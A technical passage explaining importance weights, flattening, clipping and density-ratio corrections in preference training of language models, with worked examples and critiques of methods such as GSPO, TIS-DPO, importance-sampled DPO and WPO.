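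Gradient clipping shrinks the combined gradient of a batch, but by then a few large weights may already have determined its direction, as *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* points out.

### Flattening and relative density ratios

Flattening replaces w with w^η, where η lies between 0 and 1. The weighted data then represent a distribution proportional to μ^(1−η) · π^η, a weighted geometric mean of the two policies. If the log-weights are normally distributed and the flattened weights are rescaled to average 1, flattening multiplies the logarithm of the second moment by η². For the same 500-token responses, setting η = 0.5 reduces the second moment from 145 to about 3.5, which raises the effective share to 29%.

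Shen and colleagues' derivation gives a reason for this choice. Among all distributions Q, the geometric mean minimizes (1 − η)·KL(Q‖μ) + η·KL(Q‖π). If KL divergence is the right measure of distance, the geometric mean is therefore the best compromise between staying near the data and reaching the target. Very small powers remove nearly all of the correction. Ackermann and colleagues used a power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014.

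A relative density ratio divides by a mixture of both policies:

w_λ = π / ( λπ + (1 − λ)μ ) = w / ( λw + 1 − λ )

The relative density ratio can never exceed 1/λ, so using it works like a smooth cap on the weights. The mixing parameter is defined differently across papers. In Ackermann and colleagues' work, α is the data policy's share of the mixture, so their setting of 0.9 limits the weights to 10. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization*, α is the share of the distribution in the numerator, so 0.9 would limit the ratio to 1.11.

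The relative ratio is an exact importance weight for responses sampled from the mixture. But preference data are sampled from μ alone, so weighting them by this ratio gives a distribution proportional to 1 / ( λ/μ + (1 − λ)/π ), a weighted harmonic mean of μ and π.

The table shows each method applied to the running example, with λ = 0.5 for the relative ratio. The last column shows the result of applying each method to the pair weights and refitting the one-parameter reward model from the previous section, in the misspecified case where the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.

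| Method | Weights on A, B, C | Distribution represented | Average reward | Effective share | Fitted t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.64 |
| Exact weights | 0.4, 1, 2.5 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.30 | 61% | 0.23 |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 0.4, 1, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 1.13 | 77% | 0.36 |
| Flattened, power 0.5 | 0.63, 1, 1.58 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 1.00 | 87% | 0.43 |
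| Relative ratio, λ = 0.5 | 0.57, 1, 1.43 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 1.00 | 87% | 0.43 |

Even with unlimited data, each row would give a different t, because each one fits the reward model to a different mix of responses. Fitting with the exact weights gives the model that is best for the current policy. Fitting with the flattened weights gives the one that is best for a policy about halfway between the current one and the one that wrote the data. Flattening may still be reasonable, since a less noisy estimate of the second model can be closer to the truth than a very noisy estimate of the first. But a developer who tunes the cap also changes which policy the reward model is fitted for.

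Some altered weights don't correspond to a distribution between the two policies. Shen and colleagues add a limit on variance to their compromise, and this multiplies the flattened weight by a factor that decays exponentially as the ratio w grows. In practice, they weight responses with above-average reward by w²·e^(3(1−w)). This weight peaks at w = 2/3 and is only 0.07 at w = 2.5, so it suppresses the responses that an importance weight would emphasize. Their method still did best in their tests, so good training results don't show that the weights corrected the distribution. With a 30-billion-parameter model and eight updates per batch of responses, it averaged 66.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.3% for the next best method.

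### Self-normalization and missing data

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples:

Σ wᵢ fᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights, so any factor shared by all the weights cancels. It also removes the part of the noise that comes from the average weight being too high or too low. In the earlier sample of 100 responses, with 40 of A, 36 of B and 24 of C, the exact weights gave an average reward of 1.56 instead of 1.3. Those weights sum to 112, so self-normalization gives 156/112 ≈ 1.39. The estimate has a small bias that is inversely proportional to the sample size, and with accurate weights the data still represent the current policy.

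During training, dividing the weights by their average over the whole dataset only rescales the loss, but dividing by the average within each small batch can change the target. In a batch of two BC pairs, for example, each pair would get a weight of 1 instead of 2.5. If a developer normalizes within each prompt and every prompt has one pair, every weight becomes 1, which removes the correction.

No method in this section, including self-normalization, can supply responses missing from the data. Q(y) contains the factor μ(y), so it is zero wherever the data policy's probability is zero, for any φ. In the earlier example of a data policy that never writes C, the exact weights average 0.5 because the other half of the current policy's probability is on C. Self-normalization changes the weighted average reward from 0.3 to 0.6, which is the correct average for a current policy that never writes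 C. It also removes the warning sign of an average weight below 1, since the normalized weights average 1.

### Length-normalized ratios

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, a reinforcement-learning method that the Qwen team at Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. It takes the density ratio of a whole response and raises it to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens:

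s = ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) )^(1/T)

Here μ is a slightly older copy of the model, and this copy wrote the responses. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Zheng and colleagues chose it to reduce variance and to put responses of all lengths on one scale, so that a single clipping range would work for all of them.

This method flattens the ratio by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is the response length. The weighted data then represent a distribution proportional to μ^(1−1/T) · π^(1/T), which is almost exactly μ when T is large. A 500-token response with a true ratio of 50 gets a weight of 1.008. Shen and colleagues also object that the method can give the same weight to responses whose true ratios are very different. If every token ratio is 1.01, a 100-token response has a true ratio of 2.7 and a 500-token response has one of 145, but both get a weight of 1.01.

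Zheng and colleagues set the clipping limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004 for responses of all lengths, which lets the full ratio vary more for longer responses. The upper limit corresponds to a full ratio of about 1.5 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 55 for one of 10,000 tokens. The logarithm of this full-ratio limit grows in proportion to length, while the spread of the log-ratio typically grows with the square root of length, so long responses exceed the limit less often.

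According to Shen and colleagues, length normalization favors long responses, and this bias can reinforce itself. In one of their GSPO runs, responses grew to nearly 3,000 tokens before training collapsed around step 1,200. When they added the power 1/T to their own method, training became unstable around step 350, but it stayed stable without it. Zheng and colleagues reported stable training with GSPO throughout, so length normalization doesn't always cause a collapse. The two groups used different starting models and training setups.

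### Weights on single tokens

Another way to avoid the product of hundreds of ratios is to weight each token's contribution to the gradient separately. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, weights each token by its own ratio alone, r_t. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the product of the ratios up to and including that token, r₁ · r₂ · … · r_t.

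These weights correspond to a different distribution over responses at each position. Using r_t alone corresponds to sampling token t from the current policy and every other token from the data policy. Using the cumulative product corresponds to sampling every token through token t from the current policy and the rest from the data policy. Neither scheme matches a single distribution over whole responses, as Shen and colleagues show for GRPO's weights.

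Suppose the token ratios are independent and each has a χ² divergence of 0.01. At token 100 of a 500-token response, the variance of the weight is 0.01 for that token's ratio alone, 1.7 for the cumulative product of the ratios up to that token, and 144 for the product over the full response. Zhang and colleagues prove that the cumulative product gives an unbiased gradient if the training signal at token t depends only on the text up to that point. But their experiments, like GRPO, apply a single score for the finished response to every token. That score depends partly on how the older model continued the text after token t, so the proof doesn't fully cover the method they tested.

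In DPO, the loss doesn't split into separate token losses, because the logistic function applies to the sum over all tokens. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, therefore put token weights inside the loss, where they multiply each token's log-ratio:

Σ wᵢ β log( π(yᵢ⁺) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺) ) − Σ wⱼ β log( π(yⱼ⁻) / π_ref(yⱼ⁻) )

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The full loss also includes a correction based on KL divergences, but this had little effect. The weights come from two extra models, π⁺ and π⁻. In the most successful version, DPO trains π⁺ on the original pairs and π⁻ on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The weight of a token in the preferred response is the ratio π⁺/π⁻, with its logarithm clipped to between −0.5 and 1.5. A token in the rejected response gets the inverse of the clipped ratio. The weights therefore range from 0.61 to 4.5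 for preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.6 for rejected ones.

TIS-DPO's weights have a different purpose from the importance weights above. Liu and colleagues define an ideal dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward, and whose density is the real data's density divided by w. This definition doesn't involve the current policy. Limiting the log-ratio reduces variance, but when the log-ratio exceeds the limits, the weighted data no longer represent the ideal dataset. Because the weights depend on the label, the same response has one implicit reward when it wins and another when it loses, so the method no longer fits a single reward function with the Bradley–Terry model.

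### Checks on the weights

The classifier that can't distinguish B from C assigns weights of 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6, which are wrong for two of the three responses. They would pass most standard checks.

| Check | Exact weights | Classifier's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight (should be 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Effective share of the sample | 61% | 74% |
| Classifier calibration | correct | correct |
| Weighted share of A (should be 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
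| Weighted share of C (should be 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.32 |

**Average weight.** Exact weights average 1 under the data distribution. With 10,000 responses in the running example, the average should usually fall between 0.984 and 1.016. Checking it catches errors that push most weights in the same direction, such as the factor of 150 from ignoring top-p sampling. The check has to come before self-normalization, which sets the average to 1 even if the weights are wrong. KLIEP also constrains the average to 1 when it fits the ratio. If the weights were accurate before clipping, the average after clipping falls below 1 by the amount of the current policy's probability that the cap removed, which is 0.2 for the cap of 1.5.

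Checking that the weights average 1 doesn't show whether they correct toward the right distribution, because P′/μ averages exactly 1 for any distribution P′ that the data cover. A developer who loads an old checkpoint by mistake and uses its probabilities in the numerator will still get an average of 1, but the weights will correct toward the wrong model. The check is also weak on long text, where a sample can easily miss the rare large weights.

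The **effective sample size** is usually estimated as (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². It measures how uneven the weights are, not how accurate they are, so uniform weights give 100% of the actual sample size even when they are wrong. A low value is a good reason to distrust a weighted average, but a high value is weak evidence that the average is reliable, since clipping, underfitting and missing the rare large weights all raise it.

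Chen and colleagues describe an overlap coefficient, which is the average of min(w, 1) over the data. It equals the probability mass the two policies share, which is 0.7 in the running example and about 0.26 for the 500-token responses if their log-weights are normally distributed. The coefficient is bounded, so it is easier to estimate than a second moment, but it depends on the same estimated ratios. Guidelines for chemists who calculate free energies by reweighting simulations call for reporting the overlap along with the result, a convention that would be useful here too.

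**Tail diagnostics.** A simple diagnostic is the share of the total weight held by the largest 1% of the weights, which would be about 46% for the 500-token responses. A more formal one is the Pareto k, the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the largest weights. It measures how slowly the tail falls off. A k of 0.5 or more implies infinite variance, and a k of 1 or more implies an infinite mean as well. Aki Vehtari and colleagues, who developed the diagnostic, recommend distrusting the estimate when k is above about 0.7.

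The estimate of k describes only the tail visible in the sample. Weights whose logs are normally distributed have finite moments of every order, but for pairs of 500-token responses, a sample of 100,000 would still give a k of around 1, which is the right warning in practice. The diagnostic doesn't detect errors in ordinary-sized weights, nor does it detect that responses are missing from the dataset. It is also useless after clipping, because capped weights have no tail.

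If the ratio comes from a classifier, the developer can check the classifier's calibration by grouping held-out responses by its output and counting how many in each group came from the current policy. Of the responses scored at 0.8, 80% should come from the current policy. High scores need the most data to check because few of those responses come from the data policy. In a group of 1,000, about ten would come from the data policy if the true probability were 0.99, and about one if it were 0.999.

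Calibration guarantees only that the ratio is right for each group of responses with the same score, taken as a whole. With equal numbers of responses from the two policies, the classifier in the table gives both B and C a score of 0.615. Of the responses with that score, 61.5% come from the current policy, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, even though it makes C's weight much too small.

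**Balance of known features.** For any feature g of a response, such as its length or whether it is a refusal, the weighted average of g over the dataset should match its plain average over new samples from the current policy. This check is easy to run because it needs no preference labels. It is also the check that exposes the problem with the classifier in the table, if g measures how often C appears. Length is worth checking too, because self-normalization doesn't remove the length bias caused by per-token errors.

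Balance on a few features doesn't guarantee balance on the rest, as the kernel mean matching example showed. Features used to fit the ratio are also poor tests of it, since the fit may have balanced them by construction. If the developer has clipped or flattened the weights, some imbalance is expected and shows how far the target has moved.

**Sensitivity to the cap.** Training can be repeated with several caps. In the misspecified example, caps of 1, 1.5 and 2 give a fitted t of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.29, and removing the cap gives 0.23. This steady drift means the result depends on the largest weights, so their accuracy matters. If the result stays stable, the largest weights may be unimportant, or the network may have trained for so long that no weights affect it. Comparing caps would also miss an error in weights below the lowest cap, because the error would appear in every run.

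### Uniform and shuffled weights

Two control runs can show whether the weights contribute to a training result. One is the uniform control, which gives every example the same weight and leaves everything else unchanged, including any rule for dropping examples. That weight should equal the average of the weights it replaces, or the weighted and uniform runs may also differ in the size of their updates.

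*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) applied this control to GSPO, training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It compared a version that used both the clipping rule and the length-normalized weights with one that used only the clipping rule. The training curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO works by excluding some responses rather than by reweighting the others. This is plausible because taking the 1/T power leaves the weights very close to 1.

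The shuffled control keeps the estimated weights but assigns them to examples at random. Shuffling doesn't change the weights' average, effective sample size or tail, so a difference between the runs must come from which example got which weight. In large samples, shuffled weights lead to the same answer as no weights (t = 0.64 in the misspecified example), but with more noise. Shuffling only among responses of similar length tests whether the weights contain useful information beyond length.

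Liu and colleagues tested TIS-DPO against two controls, equal weights and random weights, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a safety dataset. A separate safety classifier classified 96.7% of responses as safe with the estimated weights, 74.9% with equal weights and 21% with random weights. The comparison with equal weights is strong evidence that the estimated weights helped. The random result is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues drew new numbers instead of shuffling the estimated weights. They give the range as the one between the two limits on the log-ratio, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew uniformly from that range, about a quarter of the weights were negative and reversed the training signal for their tokens, whereas the estimated weights are never negative.

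If the weights beat both controls, they carry useful information, but not necessarily about the density ratio. Weights could also beat both controls by favoring clearly labelled pairs or better-written responses, without moving the data any closer to the current policy.

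## Reweighting preference data toward the current policy

Preference labels are expensive, so developers usually collect them once and keep using them while the policy changes. Three methods try to make old pairs approximate new ones by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the current policy. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, from Ackermann and colleagues, weights the reward-model loss and divides by the probabilities of the model that generated the data. Importance-sampled DPO, from Nguyen and colleagues, weights the DPO loss and divides by the reference policy's probabilities. WPO, from Zhou and colleagues, also weights the DPO loss, but its weight has no denominator. All three have beaten unweighted training in experiments, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from correcting the distribution.

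### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

A misspecified reward model that fits the supervised model's responses well may fit badly once the policy has moved away from them, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it at intervals:

1. The supervised model writes two responses to each prompt, and annotators label the pairs once.
2. A reward model trains on these pairs with equal weights.
3. PPO trains the policy against this reward model for 100,000 responses.
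4. Each pair gets a new weight, the product of its two density ratios between the current policy and the supervised model. A new reward model trains on the same pairs with these weights.
5. PPO continues from the current policy with the new reward model, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

At step 5, the KL penalty also changes to keep the policy close to the latest policy instead of the supervised model, because the new reward model should be most accurate there. PPO restarts its optimizer and its value network, which predicts a response's reward. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the whole run took 653 minutes instead of 549, including about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 for retraining.

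The method comes with an error bound. Suppose no weight exceeds W and no pair's loss exceeds C. With N pairs, the retrained reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

4W · R_N + W · C · √( 2 log(2/δ) / N )

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of reward models could fit random labels and shrinks as N grows. The experiments used 278,496 pairs, so for δ = 0.05 the square root is about 0.005. In the running example, where the largest weight on an informative pair is 2.5, the last term is about 0.013 · C. But if each response in a pair has a log-ratio of 10 nats, the pair's weight is e²⁰ ≈ 485 million, and the bound is vacuous. The bound of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri depends mainly on the second moment of the weights, so it is tighter when large weights are rare.

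Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained policies. The higher-scoring response in a training pair was always labelled as preferred. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against the reference answers.

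| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, two reward models | Corrected, three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
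| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three random seeds and the others use one. The corrected method with three reward models beats ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, although the gain on chat is only about 3 points. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, is over a PPO run that did much worse than DPO, so part of it may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. The method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% with GPT-4.1 nano as both annotator and judge.

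### How much the weights can explain

The weights in these language-model experiments were almost uniform because Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. Flattening alone would turn a log-ratio of 100 nats into a weight of only e^0.1 ≈ 1.1. Their relative density ratio is also capped at 10 before flattening, so no weight could exceed 10^0.001 ≈ 1.002. Small weights have no matching limit, but a log-ratio of −100 nats still gives a weight of about 0.9. Even if the pairs' log-ratios had a standard deviation of 50 nats, the flattened weights would vary by only about 5%, and the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the full sample.

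The paper's appendix justifies the power of 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. A geometric mean would use a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, so the logarithms of the chosen weights vary about nine times less than this explanation implies.

With weights this close to 1, W is tiny, but the error bound applies to the loss on a distribution close to that of the original data, not to the loss on the current policy's responses.

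An ablation with Pythia 1B on summaries, using one seed, suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from reweighting. PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Restarting the value network and the optimizer raised it to 60.0%, and moving the KL anchor while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. Moving the anchor, which involves no reweighting, therefore accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. *ProRL*, a method for reasoning models published at about the same time, uses the same change under the name "reference resets".

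The remaining 4 points are hard to separate from noise. In a second set of Pythia 1B runs on the same task, PPO reached 64.4% and the method with two reward models reached 74.4%, each about 5 points higher than in the ablation. Those runs varied the flattening power without using the relative ratio:

| Flattening power | Weight of a pair with a log-ratio of 100 nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
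| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

The win rates show no consistent trend as the weights get stronger. If the weights were producing the gain, there should be one, at least until the noise became too large. The sweep doesn't include a power of 0, which would be the uniform control, but the method as run uses a power of 0.001, which is nearly the same.

Retraining the reward model may help even with equal weights, because two reward models trained separately on the same pairs make partly different mistakes. A policy that has learned to exploit the old model's mistakes may no longer get high rewards for doing so under the new one. Ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization for a similar reason. This explanation is only plausible, but one could test it by training each new reward model with and without weights and measuring both versions' accuracy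 on the current policy's responses.

A toy problem in the same paper gives better evidence for the weights themselves. A response is a point in a square, the reward has many peaks, and the reward model has only four hidden units. The weights were exact and unflattened. The first reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and retraining with weights made it accurate again near the current policy. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while ordinary PPO stalled. This setting matches the one in the theory, with a badly misspecified reward model and density ratios in only two dimensions.

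### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen and colleagues use the weight to repair the KL penalty in DPO. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response, log(π/π_ref), minus that of the rejected one. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to 0, the loss on a pair is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The linear term favors the preferred response. The squared term limits how far the log-ratios can move, and it acts as a KL penalty if both responses come from the current policy π. The gradient of ½ρ², averaged over two independent draws from π, is 2·E_π[L ∇log π], where L is the log-ratio of one response. The cross terms vanish because they contain E_π[∇log π], which is zero. The result is twice the gradient of the KL divergence from π to π_ref.

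With old responses, the cross terms don't vanish, and the squared term restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, so probability can move to responses with no labels. Weighting each pair by the product of its two ratios π/π_ref restores the identity. In a toy problem with four actions, the gradient of the unweighted squared term could point against the KL gradient when β was small, while the weighted term's gradient stayed close to the KL gradient.

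The derivation treats the weight as a constant when taking the gradient. If a developer's software differentiates through the weight w as well, the gradient of the weighted loss w·ℓ becomes

w ∇ℓ + w ℓ · ∇log( π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) )

The loss is always positive, so the extra term lowers the probability of both responses. At the first step with β = 0.05, the ordinary term raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a strength of 0.025, while the extra term lowers it with a strength of 0.69. Averaged over every pair the policy could generate, these downward pushes cancel at the start because every pair has the same loss. They don't cancel in a dataset with one pair per prompt, so the model could drive the weighted loss to zero by making every response in the dataset improbable, without learning which response in each pair is better.

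The weight is the correct density ratio only if the reference policy generated the data. Other models generated the response pairs in Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue dataset, for which Nguyen and colleagues made their reference policy by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the preferred responses. Training starts from the reference policy, so every weight is initially 1, as if the policy had generated the data. The proof that the method gives an unbiased estimate of DPO on fresh responses does not cover this case or capped weights.

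The method still does somewhat better than DPO on HH. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the trained model's answer beat the dataset's preferred response 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, averaged over three seeds. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so the difference is about seven prompts per seed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the method scored 6.33% and DPO scored 5.81%. χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty and uses no importance weights, scored 6.85%. The method's score differs from each of the other two by about four prompts, which is too few to rank the methods.

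In summarization tests of the cap, a value of e ≈ 2.7 gave the highest win rate, about 92%. The policy also moved furthest from the reference at that setting.

### Weights that stop the training

Importance-sampled DPO had its clearest advantage when the KL penalty was weak. In summarization with β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Importance-sampled DPO stopped moving away from the reference policy when the square root of its KL divergence reached about 5.5, and its win rate didn't fall.

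Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to shrinking weights. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, with the rejected one falling further. The ratios π/π_ref on the dataset therefore decrease during training, and the gradients shrink with them. This also suggests that the code uses a "min" for the cap, since training would not stop this way with the printed "max".

Shrinking weights are hard to reconcile with an unbiased correction, because exact weights would keep averaging 1. Either the data didn't come from the reference policy, or the sample is missing rare responses with very large weights. The cap lowers the average further. A square-root KL of 5.5 is a divergence of about 30 nats per response. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, fresh pairs from the reference policy would have an average capped weight of less than one in ten million. At that divergence, the data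 provide almost no information about what the current policy would generate, and the weighted loss has almost no gradient.

Nguyen and colleagues accept this bias and call it "a blessing in disguise", since it prevents updates where there are no data. This is useful and requires no validation set, but two simpler methods could have the same benefit. One is to stop DPO at the same KL divergence, and the other is to give every pair the same weight and lower it over time to match the average importance weight. Importance weighting would have to outperform both to show that the differences between the weights matter.

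Image and video models show a similar pattern. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO loss to one step at a time. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) test two modifications of this method in *SIPO*. The first, DPO-C&M, multiplies the loss by a clipped density ratio for the step, which reduces the influence of unreliable steps. The second, also called SIPO, multiplies the implicit reward gap inside the logistic function by an inverse density ratio clipped to a range around 1.

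A factor inside the logistic function acts like a different β for each pair, not like an importance weight. With a factor of 1.1, the model needs a log-ratio gap about 9% smaller to fit the same preference, so the factor changes what even a perfectly flexible model learns. The derivation also gives each image its own factor, which would stop the normalizing term Z from cancelling. The final loss avoids this by using the larger of the two factors for both images.

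After 1,000 training steps on the video model CogVideoX-2B, Diffusion-DPO had reduced a quality score from 80.9 to 67.3. DPO-C&M, which lacks SIPO's inverse ratio, reached 81.5, and SIPO reached 81.7, so nearly all the added stability came without that ratio. In another test, Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preferences between images that came from much stronger models and that it was very unlikely to produce itself. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO made the model worse. Importance weighting kept it at its original level without clearly improving it, which suggests that the weights again helped mainly by limiting the updates.

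### WPO: a weight with no denominator

Zhou and colleagues derive WPO's weight by imagining that they choose a prompt from the dataset, sample two responses from the current policy and look up their label in the dataset. The probability of sampling a given pair is π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x), so they use that product as the pair's weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference training for speech models, treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, which avoids the downward push described above.

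This reasoning treats the dataset as a complete list of labelled pairs, but it is a sample, and responses that the data policy μ generates often are more likely to be in it. The weighted data therefore represent a distribution proportional to μ · π, so the correction is exact only when μ is uniform. Otherwise, common responses count twice, once through their frequency in the data and again through the weight.

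The error is easiest to see when no correction is needed. If the current policy and the data policy both give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every exact weight is 1, but WPO's weights would change the shares the data represents to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After the current policy moves to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, WPO corrects in the right direction but not far enough. The table compares the methods at that point, with weights scaled so the AC pair has a weight of 1. The last column shows the result of refitting the one-parameter reward model in the misspecified case, where the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.

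| Weights | AB | AC | BC | Fitted t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Exact density ratio | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| Corrected reward modeling, as run on language models | 0.999 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.64 |
| Importance-sampled DPO, capped at 2.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| WPO, whole-response probabilities | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

Long responses have extremely small probabilities, so in practice Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They also propose a calibrated version, which divides each token's probability by Σ_v π(v)², the average probability of a token that the model samples at that point. This puts easy and difficult prompts on a similar scale and gives the policy's own responses weights near 1. However, the calibration doesn't supply the missing denominator. For one-token responses, it divides the probability of every answer to a prompt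 by the same number, so the double counting remains.

In Ackermann and colleagues' results above, WPO beats DPO in three of the six comparisons and loses in the other three, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that WPO's effect depended heavily on the model. They trained two models on the same type of data, using DPO and WPO separately. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, Gemma 2 9B's win rate was 60.8% with DPO and 63.7% with WPO, while Llama 3 8B's was 37.9% with DPO and 26.7% with WPO. They suggest that Llama 3 may be prone to forgetting earlier training under WPO, but they don't test this.

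WPO may still be a reasonable heuristic when the data policy is unknown. It gives less weight to pairs that are unlikely under the current policy, which could help for reasons unrelated to density ratios. For example, it may reduce the influence of unusual formatting or garbled text.

### When another model's responses train better

All these weights are meant to make the data resemble what the current policy would write, but that isn't always the best data to train on. Suppose a stronger model wrote the dataset, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the policy starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The exact weights are now 2.5 for AB pairs and 0.4 for BC pairs. They emphasize comparisons between A and B, the pair the policy would generate most often, and reduce the influence of comparisons that would teach it that C is better than B.

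Wang and colleagues found a case where DPO produced a clearly better Mistral 7B model when the preference pairs came from the much larger Qwen2.5 72B than when they came from Mistral itself. After lightly fine-tuning Mistral, they sampled five responses per prompt from each model. A reward model then picked the best and worst of each five to form a pair.

The result reversed for models with more extensive post-training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma 2 9B scored 68.4% after training on its own pairs, 65.8% after training on Qwen's, and 57.2% after training on pairs from another large model, Athene 70B. The difference was small for Llama 3 8B, which scored 48.1% with its own pairs and 46.9% with Qwen's.

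InCo-DPO, Wang and colleagues' method, changes the data instead of weighting them. The strong model writes the first few tokens of each response, usually two to eight, and the policy writes the rest. Four tokens are often enough to make a difference. In one example, the policy on its own declined to describe a specific event but gave a full answer when the response began with "A few years ago". The reward model scored these combined responses nearly as high as the strong model's own, and they were almost as probable under the policy as its own responses.

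The policy generates most of the tokens, so most of the density-ratio mismatch is confined to a short opening. The rest comes from sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. DPO on these responses raised Gemma's score from 68.4% to 71.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Wang and colleagues tuned its learning rate and prefix length but took the settings for training on the policy's own data from earlier work.

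Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, provide broader evidence that the quality of responses can matter more than how closely they match the current policy. They trained 225 models with each of four algorithms, using either a dataset's original responses or new ones from the model about to be trained. Most algorithms did best with the original responses on Magpie-Air, where a stronger model had written them, and with new responses on UltraFeedback, where the original ones were worse than what the models could already write.

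Which responses worked better also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. In tests of their own algorithm on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues found that the model's own samples worked better at β = 0.1, while the stronger model's responses gave the best overall result at β = 0.003. A weak penalty lets the policy move far enough to imitate the better responses, whereas a strong penalty keeps it near its starting point, so labels on its own responses are more useful.

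### Shifts in prompts and annotators

So far the weights have corrected only for a change in who writes the responses. If the prompts and the annotators change as well, the pair weight gains two more factors:

w = (prompt ratio) × (ratio for the two responses) × (label ratio)

A classifier has to estimate both the prompt ratio and the label ratio, which compares the new annotators with the old ones. Published tests of such weights on preference pairs are hard to find, but the weights' behavior follows from the results in earlier sections.

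Prompt weights are easier to estimate than response weights. Suppose coding questions make up 40% of the dataset but 10% of the prompts from users. A classifier trained on equal numbers of prompts from both sources should give a coding question a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 of coming from users, so its weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Other prompts get a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A developer needs to estimate these weights only once, because the prompts don't change as the policy trains. Like response weights, they don't depend on which response won, so they can't distort the labels.

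The weights of 0.25 and 1.5 make the sample noisier, reducing its effective share to 73%. The exact pair weights from the running example leave 38% on their own. Using both sets of weights leaves about 27%, assuming they are independent. The classifier may also rely on irrelevant differences. If users make more typing errors than the people who wrote the dataset's prompts, the few dataset prompts with errors could get very large weights, regardless of their content.

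Weights that correct for a change of annotators have to depend on the label. Suppose the old annotators prefer B to A 73% of the time and the new ones are evenly split. A pair that B won gets a weight of 0.5/0.73 ≈ 0.68, and one that A won gets 0.5/0.27 ≈ 1.86. The weighted labels are then evenly split, so the reward model learns a gap of 0 between A and B instead of 1. One way to estimate these weights is to have the new annotators relabel a random subset of the old pairs and train a classifier to predict, from a pair and its label, which group gave the label. The classifier's odds for the new group, adjusted for sample sizes, would estimate the weight.

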